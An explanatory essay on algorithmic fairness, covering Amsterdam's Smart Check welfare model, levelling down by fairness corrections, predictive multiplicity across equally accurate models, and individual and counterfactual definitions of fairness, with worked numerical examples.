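Adjusting a model to equalise group rates changes the decisions some people get, but a better fairness score doesn't mean anyone is better off. Amsterdam closed a gap between nationalities in testing, but when it used the model on real welfare applicants, a gap appeared in the opposite direction. Other adjustments have made a model less accurate for every group, or made some people's results depend on a random number.

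### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

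After a public records request, the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out protected attributes and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

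To judge fairness, the city counted the people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged and divided by everyone in the group. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation does harm, so each group should bear an equal share of that harm. It considered comparing how often flags were wrong, but decided that this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The results for the first version were:

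| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The city's measure is the third row, which is the product of the first two:

Non-Dutch: 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%

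Dutch: 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.69%, which matches the published 13.70% apart from rounding

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

The gap is wider in the last row, where non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who needed none. The two measures differ because, by the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with about 47% of the Dutch. If the city had also cut the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people,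 so the applicants in these data were not typical.

The city tried to remove the nationality gap by reweighting the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data needed investigating. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes both totals 50. The other 60 Western applicants get a weight of 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 100. Nationality then has no link with the outcome in the weighted data, so features that act as proxies for nationality are less useful for prediction.

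In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as one would expect from the incompatibility theorems. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this difference increased after reweighting. The city later said that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. It also did not try to correct the gap between men and women, although the first version had wrongly flagged men 14% more often.

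Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly. The city gave the journalists totals for one attribute at a time, which cannot confirm or rule this out. A council of benefit recipients and advocates wanted the city to drop the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

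In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Both gaps reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. That November the city ended the pilot and returned to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city still says that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

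The extra flags probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, as more than half of the people in the training data had needed investigating. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the gaps changed direction. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. The city also admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, so investigators may have judged these applicants differently.

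Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would have a z-score of about 1.4, which could easily be luck. If the figures were 20% and 24.4%, the z-score would be about 2.1, which is harder to dismiss. The city also failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data when it repeated the analysis for the journalists, so small differences between versions of the model should be treated with some caution.

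### Equality by making things worse

Suppose a cancer test finds 90 of every 100 ill people in group A and 70 of every 100 in group B. A hospital could equalise the true positive rates at 70% by making the test worse for group A. The test would then miss 20 more of every 100 ill people in A, and nobody in B would benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it is a natural result of measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, because the gap is zero whether both rates are 70% or 90%.

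Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the equality condition, which is seldom the one that raises B's rate to 90%. If a patient in B has a 48% chance of having cancer, changing the prediction from "healthy" to "ill" lowers the chance that it is correct only from 52% to 48%. For a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, the same change lowers it from 90% to 10%. Raising B's rate to 90% might mean flagging many patients of the second kind. Developers lose less accuracy if they flag borderline patients in B and stop flagging borderline patients in A, until the two rates meet at, say, 80%. A false alarm and a missed cancer reduce accuracy equally, though the missed cancer is far worse for the patient.

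Group B gains from this compromise, but Mittelstadt and colleagues still object to the loss in A, because finding more cancers in B did not depend on missing any in A. By contrast, an employer with 50 interviews to give can offer one group an extra interview only by giving the other group one fewer.

They ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the correction raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's rate. They note that researchers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell from most published results who gained and who lost.

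Levelling down has sometimes been deliberate. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed it. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues think Benton County's decision was defensible because the county used a temporary loss to press for equal rights. They say a developer could likewise hold back a model's performance for the majority until it works acceptably for everyone. But most fairness software levels down without any such purpose.

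### How often the worse-off group gains nothing

The effect seems to depend on the kind of model. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested seven existing correction methods on image classifiers, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers had to recognise features such as glasses, and the paper compared their accuracy for men and women. All seven methods lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one with lower accuracy to begin with.

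Large image models can label nearly all their training pictures correctly, so their error rates on those pictures barely differ between groups. A gap appears on new pictures, but most fairness methods try to correct it using the training data. These methods can still narrow the gap by making the model less accurate overall, since a model that guesses at random has the same error rate for every group.

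Zietlow and colleagues generated artificial faces as extra training data. In one test, this raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 85.68% to 85.93%, and overall accuracy rose too. The improvement is small, but the new model would score worse on a standard fairness metric, because the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

Results for tables of data, such as records of loans or arrests, are more favourable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight correction methods to 32 prediction tasks, which gave 256 combinations. They ran each one 20 times and counted statistically significant changes:

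| | Fell | No significant change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, advantaged group | 52.0% | 40.6% | 7.4% |
| Selection rate, disadvantaged group | 3.1% | 32.8% | 64.1% |
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 50.8% | 41.8% | 7.4% |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 4.3% | 40.2% | 55.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly shift benefits from one group to the other. That fairly describes the averages, but levelling down could still be common in individual combinations. The disadvantaged group's selection rate did not significantly rise in 36% of the combinations, and the totals don't show how often the advantaged group's rate fell in those same combinations.

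Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared a carefully tuned ordinary image model with 12 other methods on seven datasets. They counted a method as harmless only if no group did worse than under the ordinary model. Many fairness methods did not reliably beat the ordinary model, but training on altered copies of the images narrowed gaps between groups without reducing accuracy. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that, on three datasets, training with a penalty for unfairness produced models that could have served at least one group better without harming another.

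### Equally good models that disagree

Even when a correction raises the worse-off group's rates, who benefits may be arbitrary. Suppose two models each classify 50 people from group A and 50 from group B, and each misclassifies five people in each group, so both are 90% accurate for both groups. If their mistakes fall on different people, the models disagree about 20 of the 100, whose results depend on which model the developer happened to keep. Ten such models could disagree about everyone if no two misclassified the same person. Researchers call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity.

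One might expect a fairness requirement to reduce it by ruling out some of the models. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that it can do the opposite. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices a program makes during training.
2. They applied the same fairness correction to all ten.
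3. They kept models with similar accuracy and similar fairness.
4. For each person, they measured how much the score varied from model to model, before and after the correction.

In one test, models predicting how well students would do mostly agreed before the correction. Afterwards, their predictions were consistent for about half of the students, but close to a coin flip for 20%. Another test used 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam and compared white and Asian students with everyone else. The correction cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Neither measure captures how much scores vary between models, and for about half of the students that variation was much greater than before. A mild correction caused about as much variation as a strict one.

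In a simple example from the paper, a model selects everyone above a cut-off on a single scale. The most accurate cut-off is 0, but the gap between groups there is 0.15 and the developer wants at most 0.10, so the cut-off has to move. There are now two best positions instead of one, a lower one below 0 and a higher one above it, and they are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone who scores between them is selected if the developer uses the lower cut-off and rejected if the developer uses the higher one.

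Comparing scores may overstate the increase in conflicting decisions. Long and colleagues observe that corrected models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. If five models score a student at 0.49 and five at 0.51, they already disagree about whether the student passes, but their scores barely vary. A correction that turns these scores into five 0s and five 1s makes the variation about 50 times as large without changing any of the ten decisions. The effect also depends on the correction method. One method produced models that agreed on 90% of the students.

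### Different corrections change different people's decisions

Whose decisions change depends as much on the choice of method as on the random seed. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) took an ordinary model for each of five datasets and corrected it with several methods, tuned where possible to reach similar accuracy and fairness. In every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under all of them.

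That figure partly reflects how the overlap was calculated. On a dataset of credit records, one method changed 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18.4%, so their lists of changed decisions could overlap by at most about 2%. The result is more informative for the Adult income data, where the list sizes allowed an overlap of up to about 45%.

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times on the same data. These are the results for Adult, with demographic parity as the goal:

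| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping borderline decisions | 11.17% | 11.17% |
| Setting a separate threshold for each group | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Training against a program that guesses the person's sex | 11.55% | 4.15% |
| Transforming the data before training | 11.66% | 2.40% |
| Training a mixture of models under a fairness constraint | 18.89% | 0.06% |

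The first two methods adjust the decisions of an existing model, so they are nearly or fully repeatable. The others train a new model each time. The last method also picks a model from its mixture at random for each decision, so some of its instability is intentional.

The corrected models also differed in how many people received the favourable result. On the Adult data, one method gave it to about 17% of people and another to about 9%, although their fairness and accuracy were similar. Most of the methods worked largely by moving men into the unfavourable category. A developer who compares only fairness and accuracy can therefore unknowingly choose a model that levels down over one that doesn't.

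### Requiring improvement instead of equality

A developer can avoid levelling down by requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, as both Himmelreich and colleagues and Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. In the cancer example, a hospital could require the test to find at least 85% of ill people in each group. The test would have to find 15 more of every 100 ill people in group B, and making it worse for group A would not help the hospital comply. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar rule that keeps the goal of equality but adds a baseline for each group.

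Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum selection rates on the Adult data, where an ordinary model gives women the favourable prediction less often than men. One minimum raised the women's rate to match the men's, which didn't change, but accuracy fell more than with ordinary demographic parity. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as ordinary demographic parity, without reducing accuracy for men. The researchers don't say which minimum is right, because they think it should depend on the harm in each setting.

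For Smart Check, where a flag is a burden, the equivalent would be a maximum. The city could have required that the model wrongly flag no more than, say, 10% of any group. Flagging more Dutch applicants to close the gap would not have helped meet that requirement. A strict maximum would also have meant missing more applications with errors, and the city would have had to decide how many missed errors it could accept.

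Chen and colleagues also tested applying a leading correction method only to the disadvantaged group. That group gained, the advantaged group kept its results, and the overall selection rate was on average only 0.01 higher than when the method was applied to everyone. For this approach, the developer must know each person's group and use it to choose which model to apply. It suits decisions without a fixed number of places, such as loans, better than hiring.

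### Averaging many models

Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of many corrected models to make decisions less arbitrary. If one model's score for a person typically varies by 0.3 with the random seed, the average of 25 such scores varies by 0.3 / √25 = 0.06. In their tests, averages of 30 models on the Brazilian data, and of 17 on a survey of American high-school students, varied no more than the uncorrected models did. The averages also stayed fair, although the researchers could not prove that they always would.

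They did prove a limit on how often two separately trained averages can disagree. For m models with equal weights, the chance that the two scores for a person differ by ν or more is at most:

4 × e^(−ν²m / 2)

The chance falls quickly as m grows, but the guarantee is weak when m is small. It takes about 98 models to be 95% sure that the two scores differ by less than 0.3, which is many more than the experiments needed.

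Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that training dozens of copies to average is too expensive for very large models, such as those that analyse video interviews. The copies also usually learn from the same data, so averaging doesn't remove the effects of any arbitrary choices made in collecting that data. And a student whose average score is 0.51 will now pass every time, although the evidence for passing is no stronger than before.

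### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong?

Creel and Hellman, philosophers who object when one system rejects the same people everywhere, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it affects. An employer with one job and two equally good candidates must disappoint one of them, and it is hard to say that tossing a coin wrongs the loser. On their view, the 20% of students whose results came close to a coin flip would have little to complain about if other schools used different models.

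Ganesh and colleagues describe harms even from a single system. If a job applicant's result depends on the random seed, the applicant cannot use a rejection to judge which applications are worth the effort. If the applicant follows advice on how to improve, the next model update may make that work useless. Ganesh and colleagues also cite evidence that some demographic groups face more of this arbitrariness than others, and argue that Canadian law could treat the difference as discrimination in employment.

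Creel and Hellman's argument also fits private employers better than a welfare office. A rejected job applicant can try another employer whose model makes different mistakes, but an Amsterdam resident whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could not apply to another city's welfare office.

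## Can fairness be defined for individuals instead?

Researchers have defined fairness for individuals in two precise ways, but each definition needs a judgement that no dataset contains. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to decide who is similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same result if their protected attribute had been different, so someone has to decide what else about the person would have changed. With either definition, a rejected applicant could complain about her own case without first finding a group that does badly.

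### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in the same paper that objected to demographic parity. For any two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of chances the system gives person x, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of a refusal. D is the difference between two people's chances, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between their chances of a yes. The similarity measure, d, gives the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are very different.

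Will Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the measure doesn't include wealth, so the distance between the applicants is 0.01. A system that gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 breaks the rule, because the difference between their chances, 0.2, is greater than 0.01.

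A firm cut-off also breaks the rule, since people just above it have a 100% chance and very similar people just below it have none. Chances therefore have to rise gradually. Two identical applicants can then each have a 50% chance and get different results without breaking the rule, so it still allows decisions as arbitrary as a coin toss.

Many systems satisfy the rule, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the organisation choose the one that suits it best, by solving this problem:

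minimise the average expected loss

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people

Each person's chances must also lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The resulting problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently, although 1,000 applicants already produce 499,500 pairs.

Suppose a bank expects to earn $500 on a loan to Ana, lose $100 on a loan to Ben and lose $200 on a loan to Carla. The distances are 0.1 between Ana and Ben, 0.3 between Ben and Carla, and 0.4 between Ana and Carla. With a, b and c as their chances of a loan, the bank's problem is:

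maximise 500a − 100b − 200c

subject to |a − b| ≤ 0.1, |b − c| ≤ 0.3 and |a − c| ≤ 0.4

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | $500 |
| Individual fairness | 100% | 90% | 60% | $290 |
| Individual fairness, if a loan to Carla would lose $500 | 40% | 30% | 0% | $170 |

In the second row, Ben and Carla gain from being fairly similar to Ana. In the third row, Ana is as good a customer as before, but the bank now loses less by cutting her chance than by raising Carla's, so individual fairness can level down too.

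### When the rule also limits gaps between groups

The rule doesn't mention groups, but it limits how far their selection rates can differ. The limit is the earthmover distance between two groups, which is the smallest possible average distance within pairs when each member of one group is paired with a member of the other. Dwork and colleagues proved that no individually fair system can have a larger gap, and that some individually fair system reaches this limit.

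Take the employer with 100 applicants from each of two groups, of whom 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose the measure treats all qualified people as alike, treats all unqualified people as alike, and puts a distance of 0.6 between the two kinds. In the best pairing, 70 pairs match exactly and 30 pair a qualified person from A with an unqualified person from B:

earthmover distance = (70 × 0 + 30 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.18

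Selection rates can then differ by at most 18 points. Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if this distance is zero. If the distance between qualified and unqualified people is set to 1, the limit is 30 points, which is also the difference between the groups' base rates. Eva argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the rule is closely related to base rate tracking, a group criterion under which differences in average scores should reflect differences in base rates.

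When two groups are far apart, neither ignoring the gap nor forcing it closed works well. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, with 90% of the minority and 10% of everyone else in a low-credit category. A lender could show everyone in that category an insulting advertisement, driving away most of the minority while keeping most of its other customers. This would not break the rule that similar people be treated similarly, because everyone in the category gets the same treatment. But also requiring demographic parity would, in the extreme case, force the lender to give everybody the same chances.

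Their compromise keeps the rule within each group but relaxes it between groups. It matches each member of the minority with the closest available counterparts in the majority and gives her the same chances as them. This produces demographic parity and stops the lender from deliberately favouring the weakest members of the minority.

### Who decides who is similar?

Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, so it depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure puts every two people at a distance of 1, any system passes, and if it puts them all at 0, only a system that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome does. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure one of the hardest parts of their approach. They expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose one, and want it to be public and open to revision. They suggest starting from a system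 that finds similar heart patients to help doctors with diagnosis. Fleisher replies that such a system is unlikely to contain the moral judgements that fairness requires.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) thinks this difficulty has held back practical use of the idea. He describes attempts to learn a similarity measure instead of writing one down. Some researchers sort people into clusters by their recorded features and treat each cluster as alike, which needs no human judges but relies on whatever the data contain. Others ask a panel to compare pairs of candidates. Fleisher cites Christina Ilvento's work, which builds a measure from human judgements of similarity, and work by Mukherjee and colleagues that can also use hand-picked groups of similar people. Researchers hope that judges can recognise similar cases even if they can't state a theory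 of fairness.

Judges can say whether one applicant is more like a second applicant or a third, without putting a number on the similarity, and an algorithm can estimate the distances between applicants from many such answers. With enough answers, the estimate comes close to the true measure, and a system that is fair by a close estimate is nearly fair by the true one. These guarantees assume that a true measure exists and that judges' mistakes are random.

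Fleisher doubts the second assumption. If 100 judges each misjudge a distance by about 0.1 in random directions, their average will be off by only about 0.01. But if all of them place minority applicants 0.1 too far from strong candidates, the average will be off by 0.1 however many judges take part. Every decision based on the measure would then reflect the judges' prejudice. Fleisher recommends checking the results with group metrics, which might reveal a bias that nobody noticed in the individual comparisons.

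### Can similar treatment define fairness?

Fleisher's other objections would apply even if the people judging similarity were unbiased. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet those who could have succeeded there have a complaint. Defendants also have a complaint if a court raises all their risk scores by the same amount for no reason.

In 2025, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argued in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness is comparative, and that a violation of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Under the rule of Dwork and colleagues, that evidence is a pair of people whose chances differ by more than the distance between them allows. A college that rejects everyone leaves no such pair, so one might call its policy unjust but not unfair. Fleisher rejects this suggestion because a candidate who called her rejection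 unfair would not seem to be misusing the word.

He also argues that the rule can't explain what fairness is, because anyone who builds a measure must already know what is fair. One college counts race against Black applicants because racism makes them less likely to succeed there. Another treats a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because Black students have less access to test preparation. Each college can write a measure that its decisions satisfy, so distinguishing the two requires a prior judgement about the use of race.

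His last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between two applicants with the same grades and test scores: Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Bridget's distance must equal both Claire's old distance and her new one. That is impossible, because Claire's higher score must put her closer to the ideal than she was before.

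This rules out a perfectly accurate measure, but Dwork and colleagues expected only an approximation. A committee could put Bridget and Claire a small distance apart, with or without the extra 20 points, and the rule would still prevent them from getting very different chances. The need for prior judgements is the more serious problem, although Fleisher accepts that a measure could usefully combine such judgements once people have made them.

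### Is there a conflict with group fairness?

Suppose an employer adjusts a model to select more women for interviews, and a rejected man points to selected women with very similar qualifications. Binns argues that the two sides in such a dispute really disagree about why men and women differ, though researchers often present it as a clash between group fairness and individual fairness.

He imagines a college where applicants from group A have lower test scores than those from group B. If the admissions panel concludes that disadvantage lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it could require equal admission rates or use a similarity measure that treats a 1500 from A like a 1600 from B. Both adjustments rest on the same belief about disadvantage. If the panel concludes instead that the gap reflects free choices, it has no case for either adjustment.

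This succeeds as an argument about principles, but the choice between the two methods can still affect individuals. The 100 points are an average, so an applicant from A whose parents paid for tutoring gets them too, while one who faced far more hardship than usual gets no more. Binns acknowledges a related limit, which is that an individually fair model still generalises about groups, though smaller ones, because it gives the same chances to everyone with the same recorded features. A judge who practises what Binns calls individual justice looks at each person's particular circumstances.

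### The same person with a different attribute

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value of A, and X is everything else on record about them. U stands for background factors that the attribute does not affect. The left side gives the probability of each prediction for the person as they are, and the right side gives it for the same person with the attribute changed.

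US law contains a similar idea. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on Title VII that describes a test of changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes.

To apply the definition, a developer needs a causal diagram, a map of what affects what. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer notices that owners of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars and also crash more often. Drivers of one race also like red cars more than others do, but they don't drive more aggressively. The diagram is:

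race → red car ← aggressiveness → accidents

To put numbers on it, suppose a driver's liking for red cars is 2A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. Expected claims are $100 × U. One driver has A = 1 and a red-car score of 5. Computing the counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the background factor from the evidence. Here U = 5 − 2 = 3.
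2. Action: change the attribute from A = 1 to A = 0 and leave U alone.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that the attribute affects. The red-car score becomes 0 + 3 = 3, while expected claims stay at $300.

An insurer that charges $80 per point of the red-car score would charge this driver $400, but $240 if her race were different, so its formula fails. An insurer that charges $100 × (score − 2A) would charge her $300 either way. The second formula passes because it uses race to cancel the effect of race on the score.

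A different causal diagram can require a different formula. Suppose a city wants to predict arrests from race and neighbourhood. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, living there directly raises the chance of arrest. Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary regression on race and the other feature is counterfactually fair in the red-car example but not in this one.

### Predicting success at law school

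The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be few or none. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to predict first-year grades using records of 21,790 students from 163 US law schools. They believed that race and sex affected both admission test scores and earlier grades.

They tried two solutions. The first assumed that a hidden factor, knowledge, influences all the grades and scores, and estimated it for each student. The second predicted each student's test score and earlier grades from race and sex alone, then used only the amount by which the student did better or worse than predicted. The typical prediction errors were:

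| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex removed | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Differences from predicted scores | 0.918 |

The loss in accuracy is small but hard to interpret, because the researchers measured error against actual first-year grades, which they believed were also biased.

Counterfactual fairness can rule out even perfect predictions. If prejudiced employers turn away members of a racial group, more of that group will default on loans. A bank that predicted every default correctly would pass equalised odds but fail counterfactual fairness, because race would have affected who defaulted. Kusner and colleagues accept that a bank may think it unfair to have to lend regardless of the true chance of repayment. They hope that fair lending would gradually reduce the discrimination that causes the difference in default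 rates.

### Is this just demographic parity?

In the law school example, subtracting the predicted scores leaves every group with the same average. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim to prove more generally that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple methods they proposed did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

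Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies as one of the inventors of the definition. He accepts the first claim for the basic definition and simple causal diagrams, but gives a counterexample to the second. In a version of it, a college ranks applicants against others of the same race and admits the top tenth of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Consider an applicant at the 90th percentile of her group. Her standing had her race been different depends on how closely people's scores in the two worlds are correlated:

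| Correlation between the two worlds | Her expected standing in the other group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90th percentile |
| 0.5 | About the 74th percentile |
| 0 | 50th percentile |

The college is certain to treat her the same in both worlds only if the correlation is 1. Nobody takes the test in both worlds, so no one can estimate the correlation from data.

Silva's reply preserves the difference between the two criteria, but that difference depends on an assumption that no experiment can test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this in the original paper and described their causal models as provisional. A developer who can't choose between several models can require a prediction to be approximately fair under all of them.

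### Allowing some causal paths

People may not want to remove every effect of a protected attribute. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. The gap vanished when researchers looked at each department, because women applied more often to competitive ones (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). Kusner and colleagues suggest that someone who regards the choice of department as free could allow sex to affect admission through that choice but not directly. The test would then change each applicant's sex but keep their actual choice of department.

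*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with more causal paths. Race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect their preparation for college. Both opportunities and preparation affect the test score. A college might accept score differences that come through preparation but not those that come directly from opportunities, such as test coaching.

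Suppose that preparation is 46 + 2 × opportunities, and that the test score is 20 × preparation + 10 × opportunities. For one student:

| | Opportunities | Preparation | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 50 | 1,020 |
| Race changed along every path | 5 | 56 | 1,170 |
| Race changed only along the forbidden path | 5 | 50 | 1,050 |

Basic counterfactual fairness compares the college's decisions at scores of 1,020 and 1,170. Path-specific fairness leaves preparation at its actual value of 50, so it compares the decisions at 1,020 and 1,050.

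Someone still has to decide which causal paths are acceptable, and that may not settle what is fair. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers courts that base trial decisions on a defendant's income. If discriminatory hiring lowered a racial group's incomes, the path from race through income to the decision is unacceptable. If instead members of the group earn less because their culture values other things more than money, the path looks acceptable, but judging defendants by income could still seem unfair.

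### Can anyone change race or sex alone?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to drawing such paths at all, because they see social roles as part of what sex is. A causal diagram assumes modularity, meaning that one link can change while the others stay the same.

They use religion to explain why this fails for social categories. Suppose a diagram has one arrow from "Catholic" to attending Mass on Sunday and another to believing in the resurrection. Modularity implies that all Catholics could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Mass is part of what makes the religion what it is. In the same way, they say, the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so an analyst who holds the choice of department fixed leaves out part of what makes sex discrimination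 wrong. They want researchers to map what makes up a category and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrongful.

Several replies keep the causal approach but replace a change of race with something narrower. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, such as a different name on a job application. Mossé and colleagues cite proposals to study the perception of race, the separate components of race or the signals that reveal it. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead avoids modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals, in which the causal rules stay the same and a different attribute results from different background conditions.

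Mossé and colleagues want to keep race itself as a cause. They compare it to colour in an experiment where a bird learns to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail, and nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Race, on this view, is a high-level summary of many natural and social facts, so changing it necessarily means changing some of them.

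A researcher must then decide which facts are part of race and which are separate from it. In one experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. The researchers treated names as part of race and qualifications as separate. But a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, could be classified either way. If it is part of race, an employer who rejects Howard graduates discriminates by race, but if it is only a qualification, a researcher would hold it fixed and find no discrimination.

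Mossé and colleagues accept that making the list takes moral judgement, and claim only that their method makes that judgement explicit. This answers the objection that race cannot be a cause in a model, but two auditors with different lists can still reach opposite verdicts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about counterfactual fairness, which requires someone to choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their similarity to the real one.

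### What counterfactually fair policies do

Even with an undisputed causal diagram, causal definitions of fairness can produce bad policies. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a pool of 100,000 college applicants in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores. For each of several of these definitions, they found the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy with the same number of places would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

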